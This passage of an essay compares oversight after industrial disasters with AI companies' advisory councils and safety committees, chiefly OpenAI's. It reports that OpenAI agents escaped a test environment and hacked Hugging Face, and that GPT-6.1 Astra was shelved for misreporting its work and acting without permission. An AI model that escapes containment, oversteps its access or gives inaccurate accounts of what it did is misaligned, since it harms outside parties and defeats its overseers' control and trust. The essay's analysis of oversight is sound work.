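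The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report was nonetheless severe, concluding that managers had "undone over time" many of the changes made after Challenger. Sally Ride, an astronaut who served on both investigations, heard "echoes" of the first accident in the second. Foam had hit the shuttle on earlier flights, just as O-rings had eroded before 1986, and each safe landing had made the damage seem more acceptable. The board disagreed with Feynman's comparison of these launches to Russian roulette. A player knows that the next shot may be fatal, but NASA's managers sincerely thought the risk was small, so an overseer looking for people who knowingly gambled with lives would have found very few.

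The 87 safe flights between the two accidents were weak evidence that the reforms had worked. If the risk of an accident had stayed at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 per flight, the chance of 87 safe flights in a row would still have been 42% (0.99^87).

CBS News' *NASA Vows To Fix Flaws* reported that NASA accepted the board's findings. The board had predicted that its changes would be "internally resisted". Foam came off again on the first flight after Columbia, in July 2005, and NASA grounded the fleet for another year. The shuttles flew 22 missions after Columbia without another loss, then retired in 2011. Even with a 1 in 100 risk of losing the shuttle on each flight, 22 flights in a row would all be safe about 80% of the time.

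### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The explosion killed 11 workers, and oil poured into the sea for 87 days. President Barack Obama appointed a seven-member commission that included Frances Beinecke, president of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group critical of offshore drilling.

The commission never obtained subpoena power. The House of Representatives voted 420 to 1 to grant it, but the Senate did not approve it. The investigators therefore relied on voluntary interviews, documents the companies agreed to provide, and testimony from a separate government inquiry that could issue subpoenas. They still learned a lot. They had another oil company test cement of the kind the contractor Halliburton had pumped into the well, for example, and it proved unstable. But Fred Bartlit,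 the commission's chief lawyer, said that the lack of subpoenas made it harder to resolve conflicts between witnesses.

Some of the best evidence about dissent on the rig comes from a survey that its owner, Transocean, commissioned a few weeks before the explosion. About 46% of the crew surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe conditions. In the same survey, the rig was rated relatively strong on many aspects of safety.

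BP had already been through post-disaster oversight once. After an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, a federal safety agency urged it to set up an independent panel, which James Baker, another former secretary of state, led. The panel concluded that BP paid attention to slips and sprains while neglecting the equipment failures that cause explosions. One of its ten recommendations was to have an independent expert track progress. *Changing Business as Usual* quotes the expert's review of 2009, which found that BP's American refineries had met virtually all of that year's milestones on schedule, though much work remained.

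Four months before the Deepwater Horizon blowout, BP would have had a respectable rate of implementing the Baker panel's recommendations. But the panel's work covered refineries, and BP did not apply the lesson to its wells. Its offshore safety record had reportedly been excellent, so it had no obvious prompt to do so.

The government's main reform was to break up the Minerals Management Service, which had sold drilling leases, collected the revenue and regulated safety. By late 2011, three agencies did these jobs. The interior secretary ordered the split in May 2010, just before Obama appointed the commission, so the commission did not initiate it. The commission proposed going further by creating a safety agency whose head would serve a fixed term to protect against political pressure. The new safety bureau has no such protection. According to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks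 overhaul of safety culture, regulation*, the commission also found federal rules inadequate or "silent altogether" on many critical matters and asked for standards at least as strict as those of other oil-producing countries.

The commissioners also wanted an oil industry equivalent of INPO, and warned the industry not to put it under the American Petroleum Institute, a lobby group with a long record of opposing safety rules. But in 2011 the industry opened a Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

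Former commissioners, working as a private group, gave Congress a D in 2012 for its response to the spill. The government issued stricter well-control rules in 2016, relaxed several of them in 2019 and restored some in 2023. No comparable blowout has happened in American waters since 2010, but they were very rare before then too.

### Fukushima

An earthquake on 11 March 2011 cut outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the tsunami that followed flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down, and about 150,000 people left their homes. The government and the plant's operator, TEPCO, each began an inquiry. Japan's parliament, the Diet, wanted an inquiry independent of both, so it passed a law creating its own commission, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa.

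The Diet appointed serious critics to its commission on the Fukushima accident. Katsuhiko Ishibashi, a seismologist, had warned since 1997 that an earthquake could cause a nuclear disaster. He resigned in 2006 from a government panel on earthquake standards for reactors because he thought its new guidelines were too weak. Another member, Mitsuhiko Tanaka, had helped design reactors before becoming an opponent of nuclear power.

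Kurokawa's commission could demand documents and, if somebody refused, ask the Diet to use its own investigative powers. Its members and staff interviewed 1,167 people and opened almost all of its hearings to the public. But TEPCO kept the commission out of the first reactor's building, where Tanaka wanted to check whether the earthquake itself, and not only the tsunami, had damaged cooling equipment. In February 2012 a TEPCO manager told him that it was completely dark inside, and the commission dropped the visit. A year later *Asahi Shimbun* revealed that there had been enough light. A panel hired by TEPCO concluded that the manager had made an honest mistake. Whatever the manager's reason, the commission's legal right to documents did not help it when it was given a false statement it had no means of checking.

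The commission reported in July 2012 that the accident was man-made and that the regulators had become captives of the companies they regulated. The Diet had already passed the law to replace the regulators, so the report cannot have caused that decision, although the commission's hearings may have added to the pressure for it.

The new Nuclear Regulation Authority opened that September, outside the industry ministry that had both promoted nuclear power and housed the old regulator. Every reactor had to meet new standards before it could run again, and for nearly two years none ran. In 2021 the authority barred TEPCO from operating its largest plant because of security failures, and lifted the ban only at the end of 2023. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because an active fault might lie beneath it. These decisions cost the operators enormous sums and are the clearest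 evidence in the five cases that a reform gave an overseer binding power.

Japan has since weakened some of its reforms. After the disaster it limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20. A 2023 law lets operators exclude from that limit the years when a reactor stood idle for regulatory reviews, and lets the industry ministry decide on extensions. The authority approved its part of the change by four votes to one. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, said that no new scientific or technical finding justified it. The ministry, which promotes nuclear power, has regained some of its influence, but the old system has not returned, because the authority still checks old reactors and can refuse to let them run.

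### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty readings from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX to Boeing employees, who acted for the regulator while on Boeing's payroll. The FAA was delegating such work long before the MAX because it has never had enough engineers to check everything itself. But delegation puts the employees in an awkward position. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure, according to the House transportation committee's 2020 report on the MAX.

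Several bodies investigated the Boeing 737 MAX crashes separately. The FAA convened a technical review with experts from NASA and nine foreign regulators, who found that the agency had not fully understood MCAS. An advisory committee appointed by the transportation secretary broadly defended the practice of delegating certification work to manufacturers. The House committee, which could issue subpoenas, gathered about 600,000 pages of records and published the harshest account, concluding that Boeing had concealed information and that the FAA had failed to supervise the company.

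The House committee also heard from Ed Pierson, a former manager at the Boeing factory that builds the 737. In the summer of 2018 he had urged his superiors to stop production because exhausted workers were making mistakes, but they kept the line running. Most of the later reforms dealt with how the FAA approved the aircraft's design rather than with the production problems Pierson had raised.

Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States and longer elsewhere, and Boeing redesigned MCAS. The FAA took back the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. In December 2020 Congress kept the system that lets Boeing employees act on the FAA's behalf, but it required the FAA to approve each of those employees and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

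On 5 January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, but nobody died. Factory workers had removed the panel to make a repair and put it back without its four bolts. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of its workers, and listed the FAA's ineffective supervision as a contributing cause. Seven weeks after the blowout, an expert panel that Congress had ordered in the 2020 law reported that Boeing still left room for retaliation against employees doing the FAA's work.

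Unlike NASA's reforms, these did not quite decay. The redesigned software has not caused another crash, and the factory problems that Pierson described had never been central to the reforms. This time the FAA used its binding power and capped MAX production at 38 a month. It has since renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years from June 2025, let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks from that September, and raised the production cap to 42 in October. Boeing therefore entered 2026 with part of its old role restored, but under closer supervision than before 2018.

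### Were the regulators captured?

Critics have alleged capture in most of these cases. To meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, they would have to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and show that the industry intended this shift and helped cause it.

Japan comes closest to meeting the standard. Kurokawa's commission named specific protections the public needed, such as defences against a larger tsunami and plans for a long loss of power. It documented how the electric companies' federation lobbied against new requirements. Regulators had told operators they need not plan for a long power failure, then asked them to help write the justification. The cause of the regulators' leniency remains uncertain. Japanese governments had promoted nuclear power for decades and put the regulator inside the ministry responsible for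 promoting it. A regulator in that position might well have been lenient anyway, and the commission had no way to show how much stricter it would have been without the lobbying.

The case against the Minerals Management Service is more lurid but weaker. Government investigators found that some of its employees had accepted gifts from oil companies, and that some in one office had used drugs and had sex with industry staff. Much of this misconduct took place in an office that handled royalties, so it cannot explain why the rules on deepwater wells were so thin. Industry opposition to stricter safety rules is better evidence, but in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's own book, Christopher Carrigan argues that the agency favoured production largely because Congress, presidents and much of the public wanted oil and the revenue from it. If Carrigan is right, the agency was following elected officials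 rather than the industry, so the last step in proving capture fails.

In Boeing's case, the House committee described FAA managers overruling their own specialists after the company objected, including on protection for the rudder cables. This is the sort of evidence of capture that Carpenter and Moss ask for, but it does not explain what happened with the MCAS software. When Boeing settled a criminal charge in 2021, it admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. If the company had to deceive the FAA, the agency was not fully captured, at least on that question.

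The American nuclear regulator, the NRC, has faced the same accusation. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* takes its title from an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had given in to industry pressure unnecessarily. A single official's complaint about one decision is some evidence of pressure, but Carpenter and Moss would want a repeated pattern and a clear account of what the public lost.

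### Independence, access and consequences

| Body | Independence | Access to evidence | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny Commission | Appointed by the president | Subpoenas after six weeks | Stronger NRC chairman; halt on permits lost by one vote |
| INPO | Owned and paid for by the utilities | Regular inspections of every member | Grades, insurance costs and reports to the NRC |
| Rogers Commission | Appointed by the president | Presidential order to agencies | New booster joint; safety office without real independence |
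| Columbia board | Appointed by NASA, with a later change of charter | Extensive access to NASA | Long grounding and more changes to the safety system |
| Deepwater commission | Appointed by the president | Mostly voluntary | Some new rules; proposal for an independent agency only partly adopted |
| Diet commission | Appointed by parliament | Power to demand documents | Exposed collusion; law for a new regulator already passed |
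| Boeing reviews | Mixed | Subpoena power in the House committee | Closer FAA supervision, with delegation kept |

Investigators with more independence and access wrote better reports, but those reports did not reliably lead to greater changes. The Diet commission had far stronger legal powers than the Deepwater commission, yet in both countries the government had decided to replace or split the regulator before the investigators reported. INPO is the least independent body in the table and arguably the most influential. Unlike a disbanded commission, it can return to a plant two years later to check whether the operator has kept its promises.

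Of the reforms, changes to equipment lasted best. The redesigned booster joint never failed, and the new MCAS has not failed so far. Rules about who may stop a launch or certify an aircraft were much easier to weaken, because the organisation could do so gradually and without immediate harm, usually to save money or meet a schedule.

These five histories are a biased sample because all of them began with a disaster that made headlines around the world. A body that prevented a disaster would be much harder to notice. NASA's backsliding became notorious because Columbia was lost, and the same backsliding in a luckier organisation might never have been noticed. The selection can also favour successes. People who want an industry to regulate itself cite INPO because it is an unusually good example, and fewer books have been written about the industry bodies that achieved nothing.

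### How far the lessons carry over to AI

Even the oil industry doubted that it could copy INPO. *Changing Business as Usual* explains that American nuclear plants stay in one place and use a small number of designs, while drilling companies keep moving to new locations with new technology. Drilling companies also worry that inspectors on loan from competitors will learn their secrets, and that cooperating on safety will bring antitrust claims. AI companies could make all these objections more strongly, because their products change every few months and a rival's engineer might learn something valuable in an afternoon.

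*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that AI companies have a weaker incentive to spend on safety because they have more reason to fear falling behind their competitors than paying for a rare catastrophe. One careless company could damage the whole industry's reputation, as at Three Mile Island, but each would prefer the others to bear the cost of preventing this. The paper describes the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, as the beginnings of an answer, but one with a very long way to go before it resembles INPO. It suggests that governments could make insurance compulsory, preferably through an insurer that the AI companies jointly own and that would inspect them all. Compulsion might be necessary because companies could otherwise stay out, as some nuclear start-ups have stayed out of INPO.

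Another common objection is that AI is software, which anyone can copy, while a reactor is a large object that inspectors can visit. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts this for finished models but not for training, which takes vast quantities of specialised chips and electricity. So inspectors could find the companies that train the most powerful models. Tracking a model after someone has released or stolen it would be much harder, and nuclear inspection offers few lessons for that.

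*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that civilian nuclear power stations are a better model for AI than nuclear weapons. It is responding to critics who say that nuclear comparisons assume central control, physical limits and distinct catastrophic events, which it considers features of weapons. This only partly meets the criticism, because a meltdown also happens at a known place and time, so everyone agrees there is something to investigate, whereas an AI system can give slightly dangerous advice to thousands of people before anyone notices a pattern. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes one proposal that would help, under which developers decide in advance which events they must report. Reactor operators already have such a list, which includes emergency shutdowns whether or not anyone was hurt. This allowed INPO to learn from hundreds of minor failures instead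 of having to wait for another accident like Three Mile Island.

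## Company councils and board committees

AI companies have councils and board committees of their own design, but nothing like INPO's regular inspections. The best evidence of such a body's power is what happens when it disagrees with its company, but only a few disagreements have become public.

### OpenAI's well-being council

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods of suicide with him. On 14 October OpenAI announced its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. ICT&health's *OpenAI establishes welfare council for ChatGPT* (2025) attributes the council to growing criticism of the harm AI advice could do, especially to young people. It also cites Ars Technica's observation that none of the council's eight members specialised in suicide prevention.

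The members of OpenAI's well-being council were experts in psychology, psychiatry and human-computer interaction from institutions including Boston Children's Hospital, Stanford and Oxford, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*. OpenAI chose them, and they were researchers more than campaigners. They could ask questions and give advice at regular meetings, but OpenAI made every decision.

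OpenAI had already consulted some council members informally about parental controls. It says they helped it choose which controls to build first and made its messages to parents of distressed teenagers sound more caring. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) also mentions working with the council on a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. These are OpenAI's own accounts, and they leave out what it would have built without the advice. Making messages kinder is also easy to agree to because it costs the company almost nothing.

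#### The adult-mode dispute

The council's first serious disagreement with OpenAI was over letting ChatGPT offer erotica to adults. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had already promised this on X, a few hours after the company introduced the council. His staff had no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation.

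OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, and all eight members reportedly opposed it. They warned that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, referring to users who had killed themselves after growing attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told the council that it intended to go ahead, and it continued the work.

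The warning about minors was well founded. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports, also citing the Journal, that OpenAI's age-prediction software at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. With around 100 million under-age users a week, that error rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be perfect.

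OpenAI first planned to launch adult mode in December 2025 and then in the first quarter of 2026. In early March it postponed the feature again, saying it wanted to "focus on work that is a higher priority for more users". It acknowledged that internal concerns and technical problems had played a part, but said the feature was still coming. On 26 March it put the feature on hold indefinitely. According to *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026), the company now wanted to do long-term research on sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before making any decision.

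Adult mode still had no launch date in September, when the Brazilian newspaper A Crítica described the restrictions on erotic content as in force (*ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos*, 2026). OpenAI does not appear to have announced a date since, so as of early December 2026 the company has shelved the feature but not abandoned it.

#### Did the council cause the delay?

News reports disagree about what held back ChatGPT's adult mode, partly because they summarise different newspapers. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Delays ChatGPT ‘Adult Mode’ Rollout Amid Internal Pushback and Tech Issues*, which follows the Wall Street Journal, connects the delay to the advisers' objections. Heise's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode*, which follows the Financial Times, reports that criticism from investors and resistance inside the company were decisive.

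OpenAI certainly had enough other reasons to shelve adult mode. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) describes engineers struggling to make the feature work at all. OpenAI had trained its models to avoid sexual content, and when engineers used sexual material to reverse this, the models also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out. Some investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths and had just listed them for investors among the main risks to its business. In the same week, it was closing another side project, its video app Sora.

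The Journal's account of the January meeting appeared after OpenAI postponed the feature in early March, so the publicity cannot have caused that postponement, though the private objections could have. The account appeared before 26 March, when OpenAI changed the delay to an indefinite hold. By then, anyone deciding whether to continue with the feature could read that the company's own experts had opposed it, in a report containing a phrase that a bereaved family's lawyer might quote against the company.

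The reason OpenAI eventually gave also partly overlaps with the council's argument. Faulty age checks and nervous investors were good reasons to stop, but they don't explain why the company said it needed to study emotional attachment, which was one of the council's two main concerns. However, employees had raised similar worries about compulsive use and about chatbots displacing real relationships, so OpenAI may have got the idea from them.

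The council probably contributed something, but adult mode would probably have stalled in March even without it. The clearest evidence of how much influence the council had on its own is that OpenAI kept going for two months after the January meeting, although the members were experts on this question and unanimously opposed the plan. An internal document from February postponing the launch and citing the council's advice would change this assessment.

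### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI created its other oversight body after dissent among its own staff. In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, who had led a safety team with him, left the company. Fortune reported that Leike accused it of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products". Less than two weeks later, OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee of four directors: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. It could make recommendations to the full board. Paul Nakasone, a retired general, joined in June.

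Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, joined the committee in August 2024, when OpenAI still listed Altman as a member. In September, Altman left, Kolter became chair, and OpenAI gave the committee authority, along with the full board, to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee had begun less than four months earlier as an advisory body that included Altman, the person it was supposed to check. Critics had attacked his membership from the start, and their complaints may have helped bring about the change, although OpenAI presented it as the result of the committee's own 90-day review.

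The committee's powers gained firmer legal backing in October 2025. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the change. The two officials obtained commitments in return. The committee would belong to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company. It could require safety measures, including halting a release that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow. Kolter would stay off the company's board but could attend its meetings. On safety and security, the company's directors would have to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests.

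The committee's power is binding in the sense used here, because breaking a commitment to an attorney general invites legal action, whereas OpenAI could have quietly dropped a promise made in a blog post. But the committee is less independent than its powers suggest. Its members are directors, and when the restructuring took effect, all of them except Kolter also sat on the board of the company they were overseeing.

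#### What the committee is known to have done

Very little about the committee's work is public. In an interview with the Associated Press in November 2025, Kolter said that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until the company had taken certain precautions. Asked whether it had ever done so, he declined to answer because its proceedings are confidential.

The committee's first widely publicised test came in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. A company spokesperson told Forlini (2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*) that OpenAI was reviewing the incident with outside advisers "and with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". This is OpenAI's own description of the committee's role, and it doesn't show when the directors learned of the hack, what they asked for, or whether they changed the review.

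In a letter to Altman dated 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) asked when the committee had first heard of the breaches, what part it had played in the investigation, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations. He set a deadline of 24 September, and no answer appears to be public.

The letter also criticised OpenAI for releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six weeks after disclosing its part in the hack, even though OpenAI admitted that the new model was "less monitorable". The committee has the final say on releases, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. If so, it either approved the model or chose not to stop it. That decision could have been reasonable, perhaps with conditions attached, but the committee has published no reasons by which to judge it.

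#### A critic takes a seat

On the day of Blumenthal's letter, the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano was joining its board and the committee. Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, had helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, then left in 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit. He had also advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and the nonprofit, but the Foundation describes him as a non-voting observer on the company's board.

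Christiano, a well-known pessimist about AI, joined the OpenAI board weeks after a scandal, which looks like the start of co-optation. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) makes it easier to check whether it was. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and he put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He also wrote that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour they could verify.

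Unlike most critics who join such bodies, Christiano left a clear statement of his views when he started, so readers can ask him what changed if he is much more relaxed about OpenAI in 2028. His seat also gives him a share in the power to halt releases, which the well-being council's members never had. There is no evidence yet that he has restrained OpenAI or softened towards it.

#### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

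On 28 September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that, compared with its predecessor, the model was less honest with users about what it had and had not done and more likely to push ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

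CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for a "seemingly unilateral" decision but argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

There seems to be no public record that the Safety and Security Committee took part. The published explanation came from Jain, and the concerns she described came from the company's own tests. The committee may have ordered the cancellation in private. Managers may have expected it to refuse and cancelled the release themselves to avoid the argument. Or Jain's team may have persuaded the executives, and the committee heard about it afterwards. The cancellation is good evidence that someone at OpenAI could stop a valuable release, but we can learn almost nothing about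 the committee from it.

Christiano had joined less than three weeks earlier, but the timing is poor evidence that he deserves the credit, especially as OpenAI had recently paused the development of other models over similar concerns. The company released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### Google, Axon and Meta

Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, announced on 26 March 2019, lasted nine days. Its purpose was to discuss how to apply Google's AI principles. Google had published these in 2018 in response to protests by thousands of employees against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. The council's eight members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They were to meet four times that year and offer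 advice, and Google would publish a summary of their discussions.

More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove James because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. One member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. On 4 April Google dissolved the council before it had met. Because the dispute was about who should sit on the council, it is not evidence of whether Google would have taken the council's advice. It shows that a council chosen to win over some critics can anger others, and that Google feared its own employees more than the embarrassment of cancelling the project.

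#### Axon's ethics board

Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in April 2018 as it moved into AI. No particular accident prompted this, but civil rights groups were already worried about police use of the technology, and more than 40 of them wrote to the board on the day Axon announced it. Its members included lawyers, technologists, civil liberties advocates and people with police experience. They could only advise the company and publish reports.

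The board had an early success in 2019, when it recommended against putting facial recognition on body cameras and gave its reasons publicly. Axon agreed not to sell the feature for the time being, though some of its customers might well have wanted it.

In 2022 the board voted eight to four against Axon's proposal for a small police trial of drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, on 24 May, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop school shootings, a far more ambitious plan than the one the board had rejected. The board objected publicly the same day. By 5 June nine members had decided to resign, and that evening Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, said the company was pausing the project.

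This comes unusually close to a controlled comparison. The same people raised essentially the same objection with the same company twice, failing with a private vote and succeeding with a public protest. But many other people were attacking the school plan by the time of the protest, and news of the pause came out together with news of the resignations, so Smith may have been reacting to the criticism in general.

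Both of the board's achievements have since weakened. Axon created a new advisory council after the resignations, and in 2023 it bought Sky-Hero, which makes small drones for police and military units. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras with facial recognition. Axon had followed the board's advice on facial recognition for six years, a fairly long time for voluntary advice. It could argue that the technology had become more accurate in that time, but most of the board members who would have asked for proof had left.

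#### Meta's conservative adviser

Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Meta settled in August on undisclosed terms and made him an adviser on ideological and political bias in its AI. It has published no description of his powers.

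In a joint statement, Meta and Starbuck said that the company had made great progress on accuracy and bias since it began working with him. There is reason to doubt that he caused much of this, because Meta had already said in early April, before Starbuck sued, that leading AI models leaned left and that it was working to correct this. It said so when it released its Llama 4 models. Starbuck probably does deserve credit for getting Meta to correct the false claims about him, but he did that by suing the company, not by working with it.

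No disagreement between Starbuck and Meta has become public since he took the role. People who consider his politics extreme see the appointment as a concession to a bully, while his supporters see a man helping to fix the fault that wronged him. Either view could be right even if he has not changed the chatbot. Testing whether he changed it would require comparing its answers to the same political questions before and after his advice, along with a record of what he asked for.

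### Incident or protest

| Body | What came before it | Formal power | Disagreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's well-being council | AI incident: a teenager's suicide and a lawsuit | Advice | All eight reportedly opposed adult mode | OpenAI continued, then shelved it for several reasons |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Protest: departures of safety staff | Advice at first; can now halt releases | None public | Unknown |
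| Google's council | Protest: staff opposition to a military contract | Advice | Staff objected to a member | Google dissolved it before it met |
| Axon's ethics board | General concern about AI in policing | Advice and public reports | Voted 8–4 against a Taser drone trial | Axon announced a larger plan, then paused it |
| Meta's adviser | AI incident: false statements and a lawsuit | None published | None public | Unknown |

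Only two of the five appointments followed harm done by an AI system, and neither came with any known power over decisions. Only the Safety and Security Committee has binding power, and it obtained its strongest guarantees when OpenAI badly wanted a restructuring that two state attorneys general could obstruct. This fits Selznick's account of co-optation, because the attorneys general could block something OpenAI wanted, while the well-being council's members could only embarrass the company. But Starbuck's lawsuit gave him more leverage than most critics have, and he still received only a vague title and perhaps money.

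With only five examples, this pattern could easily be a coincidence. All five also reached the newspapers, which would not cover a council that gets along quietly with its company.

### Is resignation an adviser's strongest power?

Advisers who cannot stop a product can still resign, which people often describe as their strongest leverage. Axon is the best evidence for this. Nine members resigned together and explained why publicly, leaving the company without most of a board it had been proud of. Leike's departure from OpenAI is also evidence, if employees count as advisers, because OpenAI formed a safety committee within two weeks. But the committee initially included Altman, and creating a stronger version took several more months and much outside criticism.

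Other cases cast doubt on whether advisers' resignations change company decisions. Google carried on when Acquisti left its council, and gave in only after thousands of its employees, who are harder to replace than advisers, objected. OpenAI shelved adult mode without any member of its council publicly resigning over it. Axon dropped facial recognition in 2019 because of a published report, while its whole board was still in place.

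An unexplained resignation may achieve nothing. By June 2026, OpenAI's page about its well-being council listed only six members, without the two from Stanford and Oxford, and gave no reason for the change. They may have left because they were busy, but if they left in protest, their departure put no visible pressure on OpenAI.

An adviser can also resign only once. Suppose a member of Northgate's council has three years left, raises six objections a year and wins one in ten. She can expect to win 1.8 of them by staying. If resigning gives her a 50% chance of stopping one dangerous product, she should leave only if stopping it is worth more than 3.6 ordinary victories. A plan to arm drones in schools may well have met that test, but most disagreements won't, and a company can safely ignore a threat to resign over one of those.

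Threatening to resign may give members more influence than resigning, because a company that has already lost its advisers has nothing more to fear from them. Members also do better to act together. Nine departures make the news, but a single one looks like a personality clash, and the company can fill the seat within a month.

Resigning can give advisers with no other power some influence, mainly when they leave as a group and say why. The right to publish seems better in most circumstances, since an adviser can use it repeatedly and keep her seat. A legal power to halt a release should be stronger than either, but there is no public example yet of the Safety and Security Committee using it.

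### Do advisers change much that never becomes public?

Defenders of advisory councils often reply that the councils do their best work out of public view. The apparent fall in accidents under Responsible Care makes this plausible, and so does OpenAI's account of the parental controls. But the company and the council's members both have a reason to believe it, and if nobody will release the records, the claim is impossible to refute.

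The Wall Street Journal found that OpenAI had decided in advance not to follow the council's advice on adult mode. Such disputes are rarely visible to outsiders, and it would be unfair to generalise from this one. People who lose an argument are more likely to talk to reporters than people who win, so leaks will make councils look weaker than they are. Official announcements will make them look stronger than they are. The council's actual record is probably somewhere between its defeat over adult mode and the favourable story about the tone of messages to parents.

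Company records could settle the question, starting with dated product plans from before and after each meeting. The papers given to members would show which products the company never brought to them. Their written advice and the company's replies would show which recommendations it accepted and which it rejected. For the Safety and Security Committee, the essential record is a list of every release it reviewed and any conditions it imposed, alongside the safety measures staff had already proposed.

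An outside auditor would need the complete set of papers. A company that picks its own examples will pick successes, while Blumenthal's letter asked only about recommendations that OpenAI had not followed. The auditor could keep the papers confidential, so that members still spoke frankly, and publish only totals, such as the number of releases reviewed, delayed and changed. Kolter could give those three figures for his own committee without revealing anything about a particular model.

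The lawsuits over users' deaths may produce some of this evidence first. If the families' lawyers obtain OpenAI's internal messages from early 2026, they will presumably look for what the company wrote about the council's warning in the weeks after hearing it.

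## The 2026 outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

Outsiders know almost nothing about how OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee works. They know far more about the investigation OpenAI allowed after its agents hacked Hugging Face, because the investigators published their terms of access along with their findings.

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two AI models when agents running on them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. Four days later OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly on 21 July. It then let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* points out that OpenAI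 did this voluntarily.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI first planned a single two-day visit, ending on 31 July. It then invited the investigators back for 5 and 6 August, and again for 15 and 16 August.

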